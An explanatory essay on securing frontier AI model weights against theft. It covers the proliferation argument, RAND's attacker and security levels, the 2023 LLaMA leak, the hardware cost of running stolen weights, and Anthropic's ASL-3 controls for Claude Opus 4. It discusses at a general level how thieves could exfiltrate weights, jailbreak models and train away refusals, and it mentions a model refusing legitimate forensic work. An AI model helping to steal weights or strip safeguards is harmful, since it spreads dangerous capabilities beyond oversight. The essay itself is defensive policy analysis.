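# Securing frontier model weights to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading

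## What a thief gains from a model's weights, and why it is called proliferation

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model such as GPT-4 or Claude also has an architecture, which is a fixed arrangement of calculations, and the weights determine what those calculations produce. Almost everything the model can do depends on them. The weights are stored in a file, so anyone who copies it and has enough computing power can run the model. Weight security means keeping that file from people the developer didn't intend to have it. It matters most for frontier models, which match or exceed the best of their time.

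Companies have always had business reasons to protect their models' weights. Since about 2023, governments and the public have also worried that a frontier model might help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or automate AI research, and that a theft would pass that help to terrorists, criminals or reckless developers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early paper on how states might oversee such models, named this the "Proliferation Problem". The word comes from arms control, where it means the spread of nuclear weapons to states that lack them. The paper applies it to publication as well as theft, because either can give a dangerous capability to criminals and hostile governments, whom no regulator can reach. The comparison with nuclear weapons is loose, and it probably understates the problem in one respect, because copying a model takes only a disk, whereas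 each new bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium.

### What the file is worth

RAND, an American research organisation, explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights are the product of training, so someone who steals them gets the model without doing that work. Training is the expensive part, with reported costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A developer also needs data and a good deal of know-how.

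To use the stolen file, the thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture. RAND put the price of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a million words of output would cost less than seven dollars. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and a thief might manage to infer it from the weights anyway. These 2024 figures slightly understate the difficulty, because frontier weights fill terabytes, no laptop will run them, and a price per word leaves out the difficulty of obtaining the right hardware. That is unlikely to be a serious obstacle for a group with money and a front company, but it may be for a lone amateur.

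Defenders concentrate on the weights rather than the architecture or the training data because the weights are easier to protect. Too many engineers need to know the architecture, and much of the data comes from public sources. The weights are bulky, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice, and hardly anyone at a company needs to read the whole file. Staff can use the model through software that returns answers without exposing the weights.

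### Four ways to reach a model's abilities

Most people who use a frontier model have no access to its weights. The model stays on the developer's servers, and customers send it text and receive text back. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters inputs and outputs, monitors for patterns of misuse, and closes the accounts of people who attempt it. These safeguards matter in decisions about release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

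Of these protections, only the trained refusals are part of the weights. The rest are software and staff that stay with the developer when someone steals the weights.

| Route | What the person ends up with | Filters, monitoring, account closure | Trained refusals | Can the developer end the access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's service | A login | In force | In force | Yes |
| Distillation | A different model with some of the same abilities | In force only while the person collects outputs | Up to whoever trains the new model | Only by cutting off further collection |
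| Weight theft | The model itself | Gone | Removable by further training | No |
| Open publication | The model itself | Gone | Removable by further training | No |

Safeguards on the service are blunt and also hinder honest users. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office, a company that an OpenAI model had broken into had to rely on a Chinese model for help with its digital forensics because an American one refused too much of the work. These refusals are also some evidence that safeguards do withhold help, at least from people who aren't trying to get around them.

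Distillation means putting many questions to a model and training another model on the answers. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that OpenAI and Anthropic accuse several Chinese companies of doing this in breach of their terms of service, and that China rejects the charge of unfair use. Newspapers and officials often call it theft. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta* reports that the White House has accused China of "large scale" theft from US companies. But a distiller never gets the weights, and this matters for safety because it can only train on what the service gives out. If the service refuses to answer a question about pathogens, the distiller has no answer to copy. Distillation should therefore be a poor way to acquire the most dangerous help, though general skill in biology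 or programming may well transfer. This conclusion is tentative, since RAND counts distillation among the methods of attack, and most of the experts it consulted agreed that the feasibility of such AI-specific methods was very uncertain.

Someone who steals a model's weights can do the same things with them as someone who downloads published weights. The model's refusals come from training, so either holder can remove them with further training, and nobody can stop them. The developer also cannot revoke or update the weights once someone else has a copy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this point about open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, as summarized in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) also starts from the developer's loss of control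 at publication.

Publishing a model's weights gives them to everyone at once, including defenders, while theft gives them first to one party, who has broken the law to get them and may or may not pass them on. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, quotes an industry letter in which 235 companies warn that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect." The signatories meant this as a reason not to rely on closed models alone, but it is equally a reason to guard them better. A breach of a closed model is dangerous only if the developer was holding something back, and publishing the model would have released the same thing.

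### The argument, premise by premise

The case for securing weights because theft would spread dangerous capabilities is the nonproliferation rationale. Writers rarely spell it out in full. It needs six premises:

1. The model gives real uplift toward mass harm. That is, it noticeably raises a person's chance of success, compared with the other tools available.
2. Safeguards now hold that uplift back.
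3. Theft removes the safeguards.
4. The loss cannot be reversed.
5. More people then have the capability, and some of them are malicious or reckless.
6. Security can prevent the theft at a bearable cost.

If all six hold, the developer of such a model should protect its weights, with stronger protection for more dangerous abilities.

Experiments are needed to show whether a model gives real uplift, meaning that a person gets further with it than with a search engine. A model's high score on a biology exam isn't enough to show this, and the answer may differ by field. A 2025 laboratory trial tested the claim for biological weapons by measuring how much AI models help novices in biology, while Claude Mythos, a 2026 Anthropic model, provides a test for cyberattacks.

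The claim that safeguards hold the uplift back can fail in two ways. First, the safeguards may be weak. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) plan for three national emergencies, and in one of them users get round the safeguards of a publicly released model to develop biological weapons, without any theft. To the extent that a determined customer can do this, a thief gains little that the customer lacks. Second, the safeguards may be strong, but another developer may give the same ability away. The relevant measure is then marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what is already possible with other models and tools. The hard case is Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that Shepard and Eastland describe as a rival to the offerings of Anthropic and OpenAI.

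The premise that theft removes the safeguards is the safest of the six, because it follows from where the safeguards are. The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model tests whether the loss of a model's weights is irreversible.

The fifth premise deserves more attention than it gets. A theft adds one holder. For the capability to reach a terrorist group, the thief has to be that group, sell to it, publish the file, or lose it in turn. A foreign intelligence service has strong reasons to keep a stolen model to itself, so its theft doesn't seem to be proliferation to terrorists. There are two replies. The first is that the file can leak from each new holder, so a state that guards its copy badly undermines everyone else's security. The second is that the state might itself be reckless, if it used the stolen model to speed up AI research without adequate precautions. This second reply depends entirely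 on the case of automated AI research.

Claude Opus 4 is a test of the sixth premise, which is about cost. Anthropic released the model in May 2025 under ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), the first time it had activated this set of deployment and security protections.

The case for securing weights doesn't require any of its premises to be certain. Security is worth buying when the reduction in the chance of theft, multiplied by the harm a stolen copy would add, exceeds what the security costs. Weak uplift, weak safeguards or a capable open model would each reduce that added harm by some degree. A sceptic who finds each premise doubtful therefore has a reason to spend less on security, but not to spend nothing. Still, the doubts multiply. Someone who puts a 50% chance on real uplift, and a 50% chance on there being no equally capable open model, should expect a quarter of the harm they would expect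 if both were certain.

Few thefts of model weights are publicly known. RAND identified one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked beyond recovery. Two years later Alper, reporting for Reuters, wrote of many reported cases of distillation but few known cases in which malicious actors had stolen weights. But many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The small number of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that theft is rare. It is still some evidence, because a criminal or terrorist group that had used a stolen frontier model on a large scale would have been hard to miss.

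### Where the duty to protect begins

Under the nonproliferation rationale, the harm comes from what a model can do, so the duty to protect its weights begins when it gains a dangerous capability. Profit alone doesn't create this duty, and a model that can help someone commit mass murder needs protection even if it has never earned any money.

Weights also need protection before release, because they can be stolen as soon as training produces them. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protecting, and three of them (training, research and the company's internal use) involve no outside customer. A developer that withholds a model because it is too dangerous to sell still has to protect the weights from theft.

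Alongside proliferation, *Frontier AI Regulation* describes an "Unexpected Capabilities Problem", in which a developer may build a dangerous model without realising it. If the duty to protect the weights began only after a test found a dangerous capability, they would be exposed until then. RAND suggests applying protections by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet. This seems right, although "potentially risky" could describe every large model a company trains. Lawmakers have still had to choose what triggers the duty, and the European Union's code of practice and California's SB 53 show which triggers they chose.

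### Two other reasons to guard the same file

The oldest rationale for securing weights is commercial. They are very expensive to produce, and competitors want them. This gives a company good reason to spend on security, but only until another dollar spent protects less than a dollar of its own value, a calculation that leaves out harm to strangers. Security also competes with speed. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, some OpenAI staff raised concerns internally even before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with rivals. One former researcher, Will DePue, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security." OpenAI replies that it invests heavily in defending against insiders, criminals and nation-states, and by the same account it moved a quarter of its production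 engineers onto security infrastructure in August 2026. Both sides may be right, since a company can spend a lot on security and still spend less than the public would want.

The national-lead rationale is that a country would lose its advantage over a rival if its models' weights were stolen. A letter that Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley sent to nine AI companies in April 2026 relies almost entirely on this rationale and does not mention terrorists or bioweapons. Senator Banks's office reproduces the letter in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). The senators write that stealing weights is less like taking a blueprint than like taking "a finished AI product". Almost all their questions concern Chinese espionage, including how many Chinese nationals each company employs, how many of them can access the weights,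 and which posts are closed to them.

Five months later, on 30 September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna warned of both dangers in letters, seen by Alper, to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Khanna represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China. He wrote that the theft of an advanced model's weights by a hostile non-state actor could endanger all of humanity, and that theft by China could instantly wipe out the American lead in AI. He asked the companies for data on every known attempt to access their weights and for an account of their defences. IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* describes separate letters in which he told three Chinese AI companies that neither country wins if humans lose control of the technology.

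Khanna's sentence expresses two separate worries. They involve different thieves and different victims, and they call for different responses in at least three situations.

If an American company publishes its best model for anyone to download, that is as bad for nonproliferation as a theft, and possibly worse. Someone concerned with America's lead might welcome it. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) contrasts the two outlooks: Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta fear that concentrated control will weaken America, while Amodei and his allies fear that powerful capabilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them.

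Stealing a three-year-old model would barely reduce a country's lead in AI, because that country would have better models by then. But if the model could help someone make a pathogen when it was new, it still can, unless vaccines, screening of DNA orders or other defences have improved since.

Screening employees for ties to one country makes some sense if the fear is losing a race to that country, but it is a poor way to find people who might sell the weights to a criminal gang. The Indian Express reports that federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia in October 2026, and that prosecutors charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The charge doesn't establish his guilt, and such a device wouldn't capture weights. Still, a company that had vetted only its Chinese staff would have had no reason to look at him.

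The rationales still often appear together. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later study of how to protect research ideas, observes that disclosure could erode technological leads and in some cases lower the barriers to dangerous capabilities. The overlap also invites suspicion. Shepard and Eastland report that David Sacks, a former White House AI official, has accused Anthropic of lobbying to hamstring Chinese competitors that threaten its business. Amodei denies this and says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Anthropic does gain commercially if frontier weights stay locked up, which is a good reason to check the premises against evidence from others, but its interest is not evidence that they are false.

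### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Saying that weights need "strong" protection is vague unless the attacker is specified. Much of the later discussion uses a scale from RAND's 2024 study, which sorts attacks into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, by the skill and resources behind them. The study then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by which category of attack a system can withstand.

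| Level | Attacks it should stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Hobbyists, and better hackers firing at random |
| SL2 | Professional opportunism (OC2) | Skilled individuals, and capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled staff, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading cyber powers (OC4) | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
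| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the best of those powers (OC5) | The most capable states, on the few targets they want most |

The definitions are hedged. An SL3 system "can likely" thwart its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers.

RAND built the scale from interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 methods of attack, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and armed break-ins. The experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each method would be for each category of attacker against an ordinary technology company with basic security. RAND then placed each countermeasure at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it blocks. Some methods are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Eight of the 38 are probably out of reach for attackers up to OC3 but feasible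 for the top two categories, so a company that plans only for criminals may have no defence against those eight.

The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed deeply about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The upper half of the scale is therefore informed judgement, even though the numbered levels make it look more precise.

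RAND also declined to say which level any given model needs, and the answer depends on the reason for protecting the weights. The non-state actors who Khanna warns could endanger humanity belong mostly in OC3, and SL3 is the level meant to stop them. China at full effort belongs in OC5, so Khanna's wording attributes the graver harm to the less capable attackers. A company worried only about terrorists and criminals could aim for SL3, which RAND presents as demanding but achievable. A company that must also keep out the most capable states, whether to preserve a national lead or because those states might be reckless or careless with what they took, needs SL5, which RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve.

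## The LLaMA leak of 2023: why released weights cannot be recalled

The leak of Meta's LLaMA is the one good public test of the claim that nobody can reverse the loss of a model's weights. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. OpenAI and Google kept their best models on their own servers, but Meta sent the weights to researchers it approved case by case, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. One week later someone posted a link to a torrent of the files on the message board 4chan. Everyone who downloads a torrent can pass pieces of it to others, so there was no central server to shut down.

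After the leak, LLaMA was the most powerful language model available to the public, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. A Meta spokesperson conceded that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended how the company had released the model. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) reports that Meta did not plan to give up its open research practices.

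Meta tried to remove the copies. On 6 March it asked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, to take down copies that users had uploaded, and Hugging Face did so. Two weeks later it filed a copyright complaint against a page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, because the page offered a script that downloaded the files from elsewhere. GitHub complied the next day. Neither removal affected the torrent or the copies people had already downloaded.

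Others soon built on LLaMA. Researchers at Stanford trained the smallest version, at modest cost, on instructions and answers that an OpenAI model had written. The result, Alpaca, performed about as well as one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Stanford soon closed its public demonstration of Alpaca, which had given false and troubling answers. It could do so because the demonstration ran on its own servers, but the training recipe was already public and works on any copy of LLaMA.

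In June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the US Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known the files would spread, given how lightly it had protected them. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to track the copies, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own machines instead. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reports that experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science. In July, about four and a half months after the leak, it published the weights of a better successor, Llama 2, and allowed many commercial uses.

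LLaMA was a weak model by the standards of 2026, and could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. The senators worried about spam, fraud, malware and harassment, and did not mention weapons. LLaMA had also been trained to refuse few requests, so there was little safety training to remove. In the senators' example, ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, but LLaMA wrote it. The leak is good evidence of how fast copies spread, but almost no evidence of what a dangerous model could do if it leaked.

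### What makes the loss permanent

The largest LLaMA model takes up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap disk, so anyone with a copy can make another for almost nothing. Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from the main hosting sites is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but that motivated ones can find a copy someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere. Nonproliferation is meant to stop those motivated users. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA had ended up in the "worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it.

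The developer also can't correct a copy it doesn't control. This is the main difference from a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's refusals. When someone finds a jailbreak for a hosted model, the developer can retrain the model or add a filter, and the fix reaches every customer at once. It can also close the accounts of people who exploited the flaw. These remedies are limited, since Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate, and the developer can't take back an answer that a customer has already saved. But the developer can still block further answers, whereas someone who holds the weights can keep using the model indefinitely without being monitored.

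A stolen copy may also weaken the safeguards on the original. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed models, whose hosts monitor and control what users try. A thief would have the same model the company was still hosting, and could search it for jailbreaks in private.

A model can also become more capable after the theft. Alpaca was an early example. Bengio and colleagues find that AI improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Many of these techniques are public, so even if a model appears harmless in tests when it is stolen, those tests may understate what its holder can do with it two years later. It's hard to know how much this matters, because an old model has limits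 that later training may not overcome, and a group with the skill to improve one could usually start from a newer open-weight model instead.

### What it takes to run a stolen model

The weights are useless without a machine that can hold them. gHacks' *Brace for impact* includes a post from a user who loaded the smallest LLaMA model in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, which an expensive gaming card can provide. Multiplying the number of weights by the size of each gives a rough estimate of the memory larger models need. Each weight usually takes up two bytes, and compression can reduce this to half a byte with some loss of quality. A common type of AI chip in data centres has 80 gigabytes of memory. Companies rarely disclose the size of their frontier models, but in 2025 Meta announced one with about 2 trillion weights. The last row of the table uses the figure for that model, which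 Meta did not release.

| Model | Weights | Size at two bytes each | Size at half a byte each | 80-gigabyte chips needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest LLaMA | 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | 1 |
| Largest LLaMA | 65 billion | 130 GB | 33 GB | 1 to 2 |
| Possible frontier model | 2 trillion | 4,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 13 to 50 |

A running model needs some memory beyond the weights, and chips usually come in servers of eight, so a thief with the frontier model would want between 16 and 56 chips. Buying them at an assumed $30,000 each would cost roughly $500,000 to $1.7 million. Renting them at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost about $50 to $170 an hour. These estimates could easily be off by a factor of two or three. They also cover only one running copy of the model, and running thousands at once would take far more chips.

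Developing a leading closed model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so even the upper figure is around one per cent of that. RAND makes a more cautious claim, quoted by Wasil and colleagues, that a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost, but only in some cases.

Hardware therefore keeps some people out, but perhaps fewer than the purchase price suggests, because renting sixteen chips for a weekend would cost about $2,300. An amateur would probably find it harder to get the model running across several machines and to rent them without attracting questions.

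The cost of running a stolen model also falls over time. Newer chips tend to do more for the same money, while the stolen file stays the same size. Better software can lower the cost without new hardware. For example, the smallest LLaMA model fits in an ordinary laptop's memory when compressed to half a byte per weight. A model that only well-funded groups can run when it is stolen may be within a hobbyist's budget some years later.

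### Thieves who keep the weights secret

LLaMA spread because the person who leaked it wanted everyone to have it. A state that stole a model for its own advantage would want to keep it from others, and a criminal gang might prefer to keep the file and sell the model's answers. Treating every theft as publication therefore overstates the harm.

A secret theft can also sometimes be remedied. If the police arrest an employee on the evening he walks out with a disk, they may well recover the only copy. They can't be sure, because he could have made another in an hour and left no trace on the disk. An early arrest still makes further spread much less likely, so a developer benefits greatly from noticing a theft within hours instead of months.

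According to Bengio and colleagues, no case of weight theft had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. This is consistent with the LLaMA leak if "theft" means a break-in or an insider taking the file, because Meta had deliberately given the weights to outsiders and someone then shared them without permission. RAND counts one or arguably two cases because it uses a wider definition that includes this kind of leak.

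No confirmed theft of model weights seems to have come to light since then, although two episodes in the autumn of 2026 could be mistaken for one. In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, warned that six Chinese companies had used distillation to copy abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In October, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recording device. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026).

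The public record probably misses some thefts, since a company may never learn that a spy has copied a file if the spy doesn't release it. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that some OpenAI employees thought the company's controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information relatively easily. Their complaints seem to have been more about technical details than about weights, which may have been better protected. But a company that can't tell who has read its research documents might also fail to notice some copies of its weights.

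### Uranium and gene sequences

People began using the word "proliferation" for the spread of language models almost immediately. Within days of the LLaMA leak, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that policy discussions were moving toward the question "how can we somehow control the proliferation of models" and the computers used to train them. Three years later, Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* used the word for the spread of dangerous capabilities to non-state actors when Chinese companies publish their weights.

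Governments can partly control nuclear proliferation because the materials are physical. Enriching uranium takes a large plant, and inspectors can weigh the product and compare the result with the owner's records. Seizing the uranium takes it away from whoever held it. In 1994 the United States flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, and after that nobody could steal it from there. Governments can't control stolen weights this way, because no inspector can count the copies and seizing one leaves the others in place.

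The published genetic sequence of a pathogen is a closer comparison. In 2005 scientists completed and published the sequence of the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. Nobody can withdraw it now, but governments and companies can still control the other things a person would need to use it. Bengio and colleagues list several such defences, including screening orders for synthetic DNA and checking who the customers are. The equivalent for stolen weights is computing power, which a thief can't copy. Transformer makes a related argument for limiting chip exports, though it focuses mainly on China's ability to train its own models.

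This comparison is also flawed, probably because it makes stolen weights look less dangerous than they are. Turning a sequence into a virus takes a laboratory and years of training, while running a model takes only rented servers and some skill with software, and the model can then help with the next steps. On the other hand, a model loses value as better ones appear, whereas a virus stays just as infectious after scientists sequence another.

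The comparison between weights and uranium holds only before a theft, while the developer has the only copies, knows where they are and can guard them. Once the weights get out, they are like a published sequence, so most of the opportunity to control them comes before the theft.

### Prevention and what remains afterwards

A developer can repair a hosted model after something goes wrong, as software companies often do with their products, but it can't wait for a failure before protecting the weights. Anthropic appears to have acted on this. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company delayed the initial training of a new frontier model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against the theft of weights and other intellectual property. Anthropic told investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its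 competitors. The delay shows that the company was willing to take those risks to have its defences ready before the new model's weights existed. It doesn't prove that fear of proliferation was the motive, because the delay protected Anthropic's business as well as the public.

Letting researchers use the model on Meta's machines, as the senators suggested, would have been a less restrictive way to prevent a leak. It would have kept LLaMA's weights in one place while still allowing a good deal of testing. Some research needs the weights themselves, such as studies of a model's internal workings or attempts to retrain it. A developer could allow that work inside its own facilities, though this is slower and excludes many people. For a model as weak as LLaMA, the loss to research might well have outweighed the gain in safety, because even a permanent leak can do only as much harm as the model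 makes possible.

Some protections would still work after a theft. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it and a thief has less to recover. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that ranks securing weights against the most capable attackers among the hardest problems in AI security, suggests that hardware could also enforce the protection of weights. If the hardware kept the weights encrypted everywhere except on approved chips, a thief who copied the file could not run the model. That would undo much of the argument that a leak is irreversible, but only if the hardware withstood the attackers it was meant to stop.

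If prevention fails, the developer can tell the government what the stolen model can do. Software companies can hurry to fix flaws the model could be used to find, DNA suppliers can tighten their screening, and cloud companies can look for customers who are running it. These responses are easier if the developer notices the theft early and has already tested the model thoroughly enough to know which dangers to warn about.

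## Claude Opus 4 in 2025: how a bioweapons threshold set the level of security

A developer that wants to protect its model weights has to decide which models need strong protection and which thieves to plan for. Anthropic made both decisions for Claude Opus 4, which it released on 22 May 2025, and published much of its reasoning. It followed its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules first issued in September 2023. In the policy, Anthropic promises to protect a model in certain ways if the model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability.

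Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force when Opus 4 came out. The policy uses "capability thresholds" for levels of ability and "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs) for sets of protections. Each ASL has a deployment standard to address misuse by people with access to the model and a security standard to address theft. All of Anthropic's earlier models came under ASL-2, whose security standard should stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 security is meant to keep the weights "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal them.

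The threshold that mattered for Opus 4 concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic set the threshold at this level of training because so many people have it. A model that helped them could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this kind of damage, and Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve by as much.

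### Why Anthropic acted without a finding

Under the policy, Anthropic had to treat a new model as having crossed the threshold unless the company could show that the model was safely below it.

Anthropic first does a quick check of whether a model is notably more capable than the last one it examined in full. If so, staff work out how someone might use the new model to cause a catastrophe and test whether it has the necessary skills. They test versions without the trained refusals, because a thief could remove those. They also leave some margin in case someone steals the model in the following months and improves it. Finally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, judge whether the evidence is good enough.

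The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, passed, but it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. After its launch, Anthropic decided to prepare ASL-3 for its next and most advanced model, whether or not tests showed a need. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 then did clearly better on such tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers said its performance differed in kind from that of any model they had tried.

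Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it activated ASL-3 because it couldn't rule this out. It reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if later tests were reassuring. Anthropic also argued that acting early would let it test and improve the protections before it needed them.

The evidence for the decision was limited. The tests used proxy tasks, which stand in for parts of the work of making a weapon, and a model can do well on them without being able to guide a beginner through the actual work. The 2025 trial tested real laboratory work. The evidence was still probably good enough, because the policy called for protection even when the risk was uncertain.

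Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time as Opus 4 but kept it under ASL-2, because it showed smaller improvements on the same tests and did not come near the bioweapons threshold. A rule based on commercial value would probably have given both models similar protection, since competitors would have wanted to steal either one.

### From the threshold to a list of attackers

The threshold also determined which attackers Anthropic planned for. The policy divides them as follows.

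| Attacker | Does ASL-3 security cover them? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime | Yes |
| Terrorist organisations | Yes |
| Corporate spies | Yes |
| Employees with no access to systems that process weights | Yes |
| State programmes that attack many targets with known techniques | Yes |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | No |
| State programmes that target Anthropic specifically | No |
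| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources | No |

Anthropic left out targeted state programmes because it expected further testing to confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". The threshold describes a model that helps beginners. A government that can mount a special operation against an AI company can presumably also hire trained biologists, so it would gain little from such a model.

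The further testing was for the next threshold up, the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme that already had experts. Anthropic expected a model with that ability to need ASL-4, and it judged that Opus 4 did not need it. The general method is to identify who would become more dangerous with the model and then defend the weights against them.

This method assumes that the thief is the person who will use the model, but a state could lose its copy to a criminal group or give it to a militia it supports. Excluding the ten or so non-state groups is even harder to justify by the harm they could do. They are on the list because they can find and exploit unknown software flaws, which does not mean they know biology. A gang with excellent hackers and no biologists might gain a great deal from the model, or sell it to someone who would. The better argument for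 leaving these attackers out is that they are few and stopping them would cost far more.

Eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the insider threats its security policy covered. The policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". From 14 May 2025 it excluded all "sophisticated" insiders. That term covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can ask for temporary access, so a disgruntled researcher with no spying skills would count.

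Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the change. The danger at this threshold comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, one that reliably gets past all the safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also thought the relatively few employees who could steal the weights added little to the risk.

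The LLaMA leak is evidence against the second part of this explanation, because it took only one person. Few employees may ever want to leak a model, but a single employee who leaked Opus 4 in the same way would have created the danger Anthropic described.

The first part, about jailbreaks, weakens the case for securing weights in general, because a customer with a good jailbreak has little need to steal the weights. Anthropic responded by strengthening its deployment safeguards as well as its security. Under ASL-3, separate models screen users' prompts and Opus 4's answers, at first only for help with biological weapons. Testers still found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic says it identified fixes for them.

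Better filters also give serious attackers a stronger reason to steal the weights if the developer neglects security, because a thief can run the model without the filters. The experts Anthropic consulted thought that most of the danger lay in long projects where a person returns to the model repeatedly. A developer can use filters and monitoring to interrupt a customer's project, but has no way to apply them to a project run on stolen weights.

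### The controls

Anthropic considered six routes an attacker might take: compromising an employee's laptop, tampering with software the company relies on, breaking into an office or coercing staff, attacking the cloud systems that host the models, turning limited access into full access, and sending the stolen data out. It added more than 100 controls to those it already had under ASL-2. Many are also used by other companies that take security seriously.

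One of these is two-party control. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key to prove their identity, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time. The permission then expires automatically. An attacker who has taken over one employee's account therefore can't reach the weights without deceiving or compromising someone else. Two-party control also makes theft harder for the insiders whom the standard doesn't cover.

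Another measure is allowlisting, where company computers run only programs approved in advance. This blocks any unapproved program, including new malware that ordinary antivirus software might not recognise. Anthropic claims only that allowlisting stops less sophisticated malware, which fits the attackers it had in mind. The company also requires extra reviews of some changes to sensitive code, and sets decoys to reveal intruders. An earlier Anthropic plan, published in October 2024, mentions fake model weights among the decoys.

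The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A low limit makes copying such a large file slow and conspicuous. Copying one terabyte would take about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (1,000 megabits) per second, but about 9 days at 10 megabits per second. These sizes and speeds are illustrative, since Anthropic's report gives neither its file sizes nor its limits.

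| Outgoing speed | 1-terabyte file | 4-terabyte file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8.9 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 3.7 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 37 days |

Both columns could apply to the same two-trillion-weight model, because compression can shrink its file from 4 terabytes to 1. A thief who accepts some loss of quality can therefore cut the transfer time by three-quarters.

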